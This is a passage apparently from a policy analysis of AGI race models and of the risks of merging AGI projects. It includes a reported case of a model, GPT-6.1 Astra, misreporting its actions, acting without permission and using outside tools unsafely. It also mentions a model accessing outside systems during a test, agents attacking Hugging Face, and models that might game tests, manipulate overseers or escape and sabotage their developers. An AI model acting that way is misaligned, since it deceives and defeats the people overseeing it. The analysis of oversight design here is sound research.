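*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which later work on AI races still draws on, of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams never build their AIs, so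 extra teams add danger only by making the winner take fewer precautions.

μ is the weight of capability. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is half the full range of capability if μ is 2 but only a tenth if μ is 10. Skipping precautions is therefore much more tempting when μ is small. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

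Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is easiest if no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that every team has the safety level σ and that one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth σe more to it than losing, so it gains εσe/μ. But it has also made a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. It had a 1/n chance of winning, so this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

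σ = μ/(en).

If this is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team has less to lose by making its design more dangerous.

In the other two versions of the model, teams have either private information, meaning that each knows only its own capability, or public information, meaning that each knows everyone's. Let k = en − e + 1, which is the capability at which a team with private information starts to take full precautions. The probability of disaster is then:

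- **No information:** 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, and otherwise 0.
- **Private information:** 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k, and otherwise k^n/((n + 1)μ^n).
- **Public information:** 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, and otherwise the same expression plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

The table applies these formulas to teams with the greatest enmity the model allows, e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
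|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.097 | 0.219 |

When μ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk whatever the teams know. When information is public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. That lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

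Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. In the version of the model without information, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect the risk only through their product, so lowering e from 1 to 0.4 among five teams removes the danger as completely as closing three of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also recommend mergers, which could reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

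The model leaves out much of the risk discussed in earlier sections because it assumes that full precautions are perfectly safe. A team with no rivals would therefore have no reason to run any risk, whereas real developers could take every precaution they know of and still build a misaligned system. The model also assumes that the losing teams stop. In the five-team race with no information, each team's safety level is 0.4. If the four losers finished their AIs anyway, with the same precautions and independent failures, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 0.60 to 1 − 0.4^5, or 0.99.

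### Why five teams can be safer than two

With private information and μ = 10, five teams are safer than two, even though each team takes the same or fewer precautions. For example, a team with a capability of 3 takes full precautions against one rival but chooses a safety level of only 0.6 against four. The overall risk falls because the most capable team always wins in this version, and only teams with low capability take risks.

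The winner cuts corners only if every team's capability is below k, which equals the number of teams, n, when e is 1. The chance that two teams are both below 2 out of 10 is 0.2², or 4%, and the chance that five teams are all below 5 is 0.5^5, or about 3%. When the winner does cut corners, the average risk is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Multiplying the chance by the average risk gives an overall risk of about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

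This exception does little to support having more developers. At e = 1, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 7.3, where the risk with two teams is already below 2.5%. The exception also disappears if teams know one another's capabilities. AI companies know a good deal about their rivals from released models and public tests, though less about unreleased systems. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember one another's capabilities.

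### What later race models found

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states, so a lead makes victory more likely but not certain. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

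Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads are very decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are level cut corners to get ahead. They give the Manhattan Project as an example of how uncertainty can drive a race. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

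In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state's precautions slow it down while its rival shares the benefit. This version is closer to the situation in which several developers go on to build AGI.

Many race models, including *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), have only two players, so they can't show the effect of adding more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms split the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

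When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

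Gan's model estimates the effect of rivalry alone, because in its main version an extra company adds danger only if it changes the companies' speed. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. With two companies, each uses 11%; with three, each uses 50%; and with four or five, each uses 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project's example, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

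The companies speed up because each bears only part of the loss that a catastrophe would cause the industry, and because each extra company is another rival from which it could win business. With two companies, each accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the total hazard, H, by at least 0.050. The minimum reduction is 0.083 with three companies and 0.106 with four. If the three companies had to follow the common pace that was best for them jointly, they would spend under 0.1% of their computing power on capability research and the risk would be 6%.

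In Gan's other version, each company adds its own hazard, and the total risk also rises with the number of companies. But companies can slow down as rivals join, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so the extra danger need not come from each company being less careful. The main 2013 finding, that more competitors usually mean more danger, has therefore held in models with quite different assumptions.

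Later work gives less support to the finding that ignorance is safest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low enough and hold back if it is high enough. At risk levels in between, both may race or both may hold back.

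Rivalry may also be worse when developers' systems are alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release an AI product early or test it first. Releasing early wins customers from a rival, but this matters only if the rival's product is safe enough to compete. When the two technologies are similar, a firm with a safe product will probably face a safe competitor, so it gains more by moving first. Shared methods reduce the benefit of merging projects when p is fixed, but in this model they also increase the pressure to release early, which raises p.

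Choi and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This can happen when testing is unreliable and the two products are similar. But they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, whereas a rival's mistake with AGI might leave nobody able to act on what it revealed.

Experiments on race games support the idea that competition makes people take risks, but provide little evidence about the effect of the number of competitors. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their opponents' behaviour, their own early choices and a fear of falling behind all influenced their decisions, so attitude to risk alone did not explain them.

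Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a similar game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the game, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Unsafe development in this game also puts only the winner's own earnings at risk, whereas a misaligned AGI could harm everyone.

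### When the most optimistic developer decides

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how dangerous the technology is, but real developers have to guess, and their guesses differ. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how differing guesses can cause harm even if everyone wants only the common good. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, a harmful action goes ahead if just one member overestimates its value enough. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. One landowner, Thomas Austin, brought in a few, thinking they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

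Suppose that several developers can each run an AI system of the same design. Its true value to the world is −1, on a scale where anything above 0 is worth doing. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly concludes that the system is worth running if its error is above 1, which has a probability of about 0.159. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers makes this mistake is

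1 − 0.841^n.

The chance that at least one developer misjudges the system is 16% with one developer, 29% with two, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for failures with a fixed p, except that p is now the chance that any one developer misjudges the system. If every developer relied on the same flawed safety test and made the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many there were.

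Rivalry makes the problem worse. If developers who fear losing will run any system whose value they estimate to be above −0.5, each has a 31% chance of running the harmful system, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%.

A developer can allow for the curse by becoming more cautious as the number of others grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best cut-off for a case in which true values are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two developers should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. With four developers and a true value of −1, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9%. If the true value is 1, the caution does little harm, because there is still a 94% chance that somebody acts. But a developer that raises its cut-off alone may lose to one that doesn't.

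Developers could also decide by majority vote. If five developers with independent errors voted on the harmful system and obeyed the result, they would run it 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a single developer deciding alone. A merger that leaves one group of people to judge the system therefore loses some of the benefit of independent opinions. A joint project could keep that benefit by having several separate teams judge the system and letting none of them go ahead alone.

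Biology offers a precedent for collective restraint. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers would find such a pause harder, because a company that paused could lose far more money to a competitor that broke the agreement. The unilateralist's curse also applies to pauses, since one developer that wrongly thinks a pause is unnecessary can end it for everybody.

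Bostrom and colleagues considered the objection that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues replied that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action. The objection is strongest when others can correct the dissenter's mistake, which may not be possible after somebody runs a misaligned AGI.

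### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also encourage developers to be careful. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson list three ways it might produce a "race to the top". Companies have a reason to look for faults in their competitors' systems. They may publish safety research to appear more responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which products are safe.

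Drug companies compete without abandoning safety, partly because patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines proven safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the companies also need regulators' approval before selling a drug and are liable for harm. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures, and their customers have trouble judging safety. A customer will notice an AI that gives wrong answers, but probably not one that behaves well while pursuing a hidden goal. The market may therefore reward reliability without doing much to reduce misalignment.

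According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. Several leading developers have adopted voluntary safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well they work in the long run.

If a single project would have a 5% risk of failure and any failure is fatal, competition among five independent developers would have to cut each one's risk to about 1% to keep the total risk the same. But if only the winner of the race builds AGI, competition lowers the risk as long as it makes the winner even slightly more careful than a single project would be.

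Hadshar and Davidson also argue that regulation could temper racing between Western companies, in which case a merger would reduce racing less than we might expect. Some rivalry could survive a merger anyway, because teams inside a single project may compete. Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris that AI companies may want regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everybody lets a company be careful without falling behind.

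Voluntary restraint by one company seems to reduce the risk less than a requirement on all of them, though the models disagree about how much less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three companies adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if all three had to adopt that pace.

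The content of the rule also matters. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. It does not limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan argues that it therefore leaves the incentive to race in place. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

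An extra developer can even make the others more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a government project which put safety ahead of speed could lead private companies to slow down. This depends on the project staying cautious, which would be difficult if its sponsors also wanted it to beat a foreign rival.

### Merging one country's projects

If the United States merged its AGI projects, they would stop racing one another, but Hadshar and Davidson think the race with China could become either more or less intense. Pooling American computing power could speed up development and lengthen the country's lead, which would reduce the pressure to hurry and could allow more time for safety work. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project. China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly faster than the United States. It might also try harder to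 steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan to obstruct the supply of chips.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of two competing states summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that a larger lead for one state lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and fears losing may take dangerous risks to catch up. If enmity between the United States and China is high, a merger of American developers could make the Chinese attempt more dangerous even if it made the American one safer.

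Suppose that four American projects and one Chinese project each have a 10% risk of failure. If any failure is fatal and the risks are independent, the total risk is 41%. If the American projects merge into one with a 5% risk and nothing changes in China, the total falls to about 15%. The merger still lowers the total unless the Chinese project's risk rises above about 38%. In this example, the merger would therefore still reduce risk if the Chinese project rushed moderately more, but that threshold would be lower if the American project also became less careful.

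How China responds may depend on the reasons the United States gives for merging. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a merger justified as a way to build AGI first could make it politically harder to slow down at the most dangerous stage, even if the United States had a comfortable lead.

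Supporters of such a programme often see the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing makes a catastrophe much more likely for the winner as well as the loser, and that winning might not bring complete dominance. Racing might still make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think China has not settled its choice, and that an American decision to race would make China more likely to race too.

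## How good a single project's attempt would be

If several AGI projects merged, the outcome would depend on one organisation's work. That organisation might be more careful than the companies it absorbed, because it would have no domestic rival to fear, or less careful, because fewer outsiders could check its work.

### The break-even point

Suppose that n projects merge into one and nobody else is trying to build AGI. As before, c is the probability of a shared cause of failure and r is each project's separate risk. Let s be the joint project's equivalent of r. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the n separate projects avoid one with probability (1 − c)(1 − r)^n, and the joint project does so with probability (1 − c)(1 − s). The factor 1 − c cancels out, so the joint project is safer when

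s < 1 − (1 − r)^n.

The probabilities in these examples are illustrative, not estimates. For five projects, the limit on s is 0.226 if r is 0.05 and 0.672 if r is 0.2. If each project has a total risk of 0.2 and half of it comes from a shared cause, then c is 0.1, r is about 0.11, and the limit falls to 0.445.

The table shows how many times larger than r the joint project's own risk can be before the merger stops reducing the total.

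| r | 2 projects merge | 3 projects merge | 5 projects merge | 10 projects merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 4.90 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 4.52 | 8.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.46 |

With five projects at an r of 0.05, the joint project could be much riskier than each of them without raising the total risk. If bureaucracy doubled its risk and secrecy doubled it again, s would be 0.2, and the merger would still reduce the total slightly. With an r of 0.2, the same two doublings would bring s to 0.8, and the merger would increase the total.

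If competition had doubled each company's own risk from 0.05 to 0.1, as in the earlier example of hurried rivals, the limit on s would be 0.41 instead of 0.226. But if aligned systems can contain misaligned ones, a joint project would have to be far safer than any company it replaced. When a majority of the five companies would have to fail, each with a total risk of 0.2, s must be below 0.058 if failures are independent and below about 0.012 if half the risk is shared.

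The shared cause cancels out only if the merger leaves c unchanged. Closing rival projects can't lower c by itself, but a project with no domestic competitor might use alignment techniques that take more resources and avoid the weaknesses shared by less demanding ones. If that halved c from 0.1 to 0.05 while s stayed at 0.11, the joint project's total risk would fall from 0.2 to about 0.16.

### Whether it would resemble its best or worst member

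In the earlier example of four careful projects with a 2% risk each and a reckless one with a 30% risk, the total risk was 35%. A joint project as careful as the best of them would cut the total to 2%, and one that matched the average would cut it to 7.6%. Even a joint project as reckless as the worst would lower it to 30%. If a single failure is fatal, a group of projects is never safer than its riskiest member, so a merger can raise the total risk only if the joint project is riskier than every project it replaces.

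That result assumes that every member would otherwise have built AGI. If the reckless company had only a 10% chance of building it, the total risk without a merger would be about 10.5%. A merger that put that company's managers in charge of everyone else's researchers and computing power would then almost triple the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades developers on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The average was 1.27 for all nine developers and 1.78, roughly a C−, for the five American ones. If the US government closed every American project except the leading one, the remaining project would probably belong to one of the three top scorers, since those companies are also the leading developers.

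The index also suggests that a merged project that copied each member's best practices would score no higher than Anthropic already does. The experts graded companies in six areas, and no company got a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any of them. Anthropic's grades include a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance, but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could threaten humanity. OpenAI also got a D+ in that area, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed, so merging the companies would not produce a good plan for controlling such systems.

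The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for these grades on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Another way to compare developers is by their safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to.

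A joint project would need a single framework, which could be strict or lax. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares how often three companies' frameworks required new safety tests, based on growth in effective computing power, which also accounts for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework required tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If it grew 64-fold, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

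Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, incentives inside a central project would favour people who are less cautious about the danger, because a manager who thinks a system is unsafe holds up the whole project.

The joint project might also be less competent than the best company. AI research involves thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which data to use and what to do when a training run goes wrong, so two organisations with the same computing power can make very different progress. When several companies compete, the best-run one tends to pull ahead, but a merged project has only one management. However, the market mostly rewards companies for releasing capable models quickly, and a company that does this well may still be bad at testing them.

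### Why a joint project might be safer

Companies find it hard to keep promises to pause when a competitor might carry on. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. A central project could set one list of conditions for pausing, and no domestic company could gain by ignoring it. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a key advantage of centralising, in a report that takes no position on whether centralising would be wise. A foreign competitor could still give the project a reason to relax its conditions.

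Pooling researchers and computing power would also let one organisation compare alignment approaches before relying on one. Suppose there are five approaches, each with an independent 40% chance of working. If five developers each build AGI with a different approach, the chance that all five systems are aligned is only 1%. A joint project that picks one approach without testing has a 40% chance of success. If it can test all five on weaker systems and recognise one that works, its chance is 92%. If approaches that work always pass its tests, but those that don't work also pass half the time, choosing at random from those that pass gives it a 57% chance.

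A single project can therefore study many approaches without making many attempts, which partly addresses the worry that a merger would reduce the variety of research. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. But the project's managers could close an unfashionable team at any time, whereas today a researcher who disagrees with one company's approach can move to another.

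The third advantage is time. Forethought's note describes the period between human-level and superintelligent AI as the crucial time to slow down, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's survival and when safety research is especially valuable. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest domestic rival can spend at most three months on extra checks before it falls behind. After a merger, only the lead over foreign projects matters, and that may be longer.

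Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project could use that time. Before training a large model, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. A board of civilian technical experts would then vote, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. The team would need approval again before moving from initial to later training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before giving the model access to more data or systems.

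Between votes, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. They might have to justify the decision to the internal compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. One designated person would carry out the order to stop and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

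These rules would probably make the project slow. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that had merged its companies to win a race would therefore soon have to choose between following its safety rules and trying to win.

### Secrecy and the loss of outside critics

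A government would probably keep a national AGI project secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against such secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimated that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new ability. He expected the delay to grow as they approached AGI, because their leaders would fear public anger, faster competitors and government intervention.

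Kokotajlo predicted that under those conditions, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the most advanced systems were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak information. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that this group believed to be aligned.

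Suppose a system has a hidden flaw and each expert who studies it has a 1% chance of noticing it. Thirty experts working independently have a 26% chance of finding the flaw, while 300 have a 95% chance. Kokotajlo expected openness to bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem, so the tenfold increase from 30 to 300 is at the low end of his range. The real gain would be smaller, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and a system that can hide a flaw from 30 people may be able to hide it from 300.

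He wanted developers to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish their safety cases and let employees criticise them in public, but he did not recommend publishing the models themselves. He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American project's progress through spying.

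This is an argument against secret projects of any size, and five companies could all work in secret. But a merger would remove some of the pressures that now make information public. Companies release models to win customers, and outsiders can then examine them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of its latest models, on 17 November. Four days later, Mowshowitz published a section-by-section review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A project that had no competitors and sold nothing would have less reason to publish a system card.

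Forethought's note argues that removing competing projects leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A central project might also employ most of the people qualified to inspect it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that it might absorb many or even most of the companies' staff, and proposes recruiting board members from the government's AI testing centre and from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. General expertise in machine learning would not be enough for inspectors, since most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

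Several projects also offer more chances to discover a shared flaw. Suppose all developers use a method with a hidden flaw, and each has an even chance of noticing it and telling the others before anyone builds AGI. The chance that at least one gives a warning is 97% with five independent developers, but 50% with a single project. A merger could therefore make a shared flaw more likely to remain when somebody builds AGI, which would raise the joint project's total risk even if s stays the same. This assumes the other developers would act on the warning.

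### How large state projects handle bad news

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual comparison for a national AGI project. Before the first test, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. Their colleagues did the calculations, argued about the results and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no comparable theory predicts what goals a trained system will have.

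Other parts of the Manhattan Project's record are less reassuring. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The committee that advised the president on nuclear energy consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many other scientists disagreed with the four about using the bomb against Japan and said so in a report and a petition. The project also hid its work from Congress, which could have stopped it, partly for fear of losing its funding. It failed to hide the work from the Soviet Union, the rival it most wanted to exclude.

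To prevent a repeat of the mistaken estimates, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the people who track foreign progress work separately from those building AGI. Otherwise, they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Another team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage and take no part in deciding whether to accept it.

Several American agencies have formal channels for staff who disagree with a decision. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each safety complaint, and the employee can appeal. Some channels at other agencies only inform leaders of a disagreement and barely oblige them to respond. Fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using these channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated even though most forbid it. It is also unclear whether whistleblower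 law protects people who use the channels.

A government can pass on urgent warnings quickly when it wants to. In 1959 the United States set up a system for sending critical intelligence to the White House, and within a year the average delay had fallen from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reports of dangerous abilities in AI models. But the original system mostly carries news of foreign threats, which a president has good reason to want. A president who had promised to win the race to AGI might be less eager to hear that the country's project should stop.

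Private companies have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for suppressing dissent and enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's safety advisory group, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. So a government project would not necessarily treat internal critics worse than today's companies do. It would also have inspectors general with legal powers to demand documents, which no AI company has. No one can tell from the few historical cases how much, if anything, all this would add to s.

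### One project can make many attempts

A single project that keeps training more capable systems makes many attempts. Suppose each generation has a 0.3 chance of being misaligned, and inspectors catch 90% of the misaligned ones in time. Each generation then has a 0.03 chance of being misaligned and not caught in time, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is 1 − 0.97^10, or 0.26. If the inspectors catch only half, that chance is 0.80.

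With the same 90% catch rate, five competing projects that built one generation each would have a total risk of 0.14, lower than the single project's 0.26. If each of the five built ten generations, the total would be 0.78. A merger therefore reduces the risk only if the joint project trains fewer generations than its members would have trained in total.

The total also depends on what the project does after it catches a misaligned system. The figures above are for a project that discards the system and moves on to the next generation. A project might instead retrain the same generation until a version passes, or stop for good.

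| After catching a misaligned system, the project | Inspectors catch 90% | Inspectors catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains until a version passes, then goes on | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Discards it and goes on to the next generation | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Stops for good | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Retraining is the most dangerous policy because every replacement is another chance for a misaligned system to pass the test. The risk could be higher than the table shows if the new training taught the system to pass without removing the fault. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it.

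Inspectors may also become less effective as the systems improve. If they catch 95% of misaligned systems in the first generation and that rate falls by five percentage points with each generation, they catch 50% in the tenth. If the project discards the systems they catch, the total risk over the ten generations is 58%. To keep it below 5% under the same policy, inspectors would have to catch more than 98% of misaligned systems in every generation.

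These calculations treat the generations as independent. A developer's successive models probably have more in common than rival companies' models do, so if a project's first few systems were sound, the next may be less risky. But if the project's tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, they may miss it in every generation.

Faster development also makes inspection harder. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project could go through several generations of systems in the time it now takes to train one. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on oversight, and recommends a fixed limit on the acceleration. A joint project could adopt such a limit without falling behind a domestic competitor. Without a limit, pooling everyone's computing power could bring dangerous generations sooner.

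### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI inspected GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and decided not to release it. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

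OpenAI had already slowed some of its training. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that about a week before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

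OpenAI did all this while competing with Anthropic and Google, so a developer doesn't need a monopoly to stop a release. But the circumstances were unusual. Other industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. A company might behave differently if it expected its rivals to speed up, or if nobody outside the company was paying attention.

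The decision is weak evidence of how many misaligned systems the tests would catch. Suppose we initially think a developer's inspectors are equally likely to catch 90% or 50% of misaligned models. Learning that they caught one raises the probability of the 90% rate only to 64%. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also fairly easy to see, because it misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions during testing. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well until they ended would have been much harder to catch.

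Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent an attempt. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already trained the model and tested it internally. At that stage, a system capable of catastrophe might escape or sabotage its developer's work, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to vote before training begins and again before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, including closed test environments for models in development and close monitoring of those that staff use.

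OpenAI kept making more capable models after shelving this one. It said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable, and seven weeks later it published the system card for GPT-6.2. In terms of the table, this looks more like discarding a system and going on to the next than stopping for good. Whether that was safe depends on whether OpenAI removed the cause of the bad behaviour or only trained a model that did better on the tests.

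In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) of the newsletter Transformer thought OpenAI was right to scrap the model and deserved credit for it. But he argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A merger would not settle that objection if the joint project's own managers still made the decision. An independent board with the legal power to stop training would do more to address it, and a government could give such a board authority over one company or several.

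## The efforts that remain outside

A merger removes the separate risks of the developers that join it, but others may still be able to build AGI without the joint project's permission. They could include foreign companies, secret government programmes, thieves with a stolen model, and anyone who retrains a published model.

Suppose there are m outside efforts. Each has a chance b of building AGI and, if it does, a chance f of failing for its own reasons, so it adds a risk of bf. As before, s is the joint project's own risk. If any failure is fatal and we leave shared causes aside, the total risk is

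1 − (1 − s)(1 − bf)^m.

The table shows the total when s is 0.1. The probabilities in this table and in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Outside efforts, m | bf = 0.01 | bf = 0.05 | bf = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
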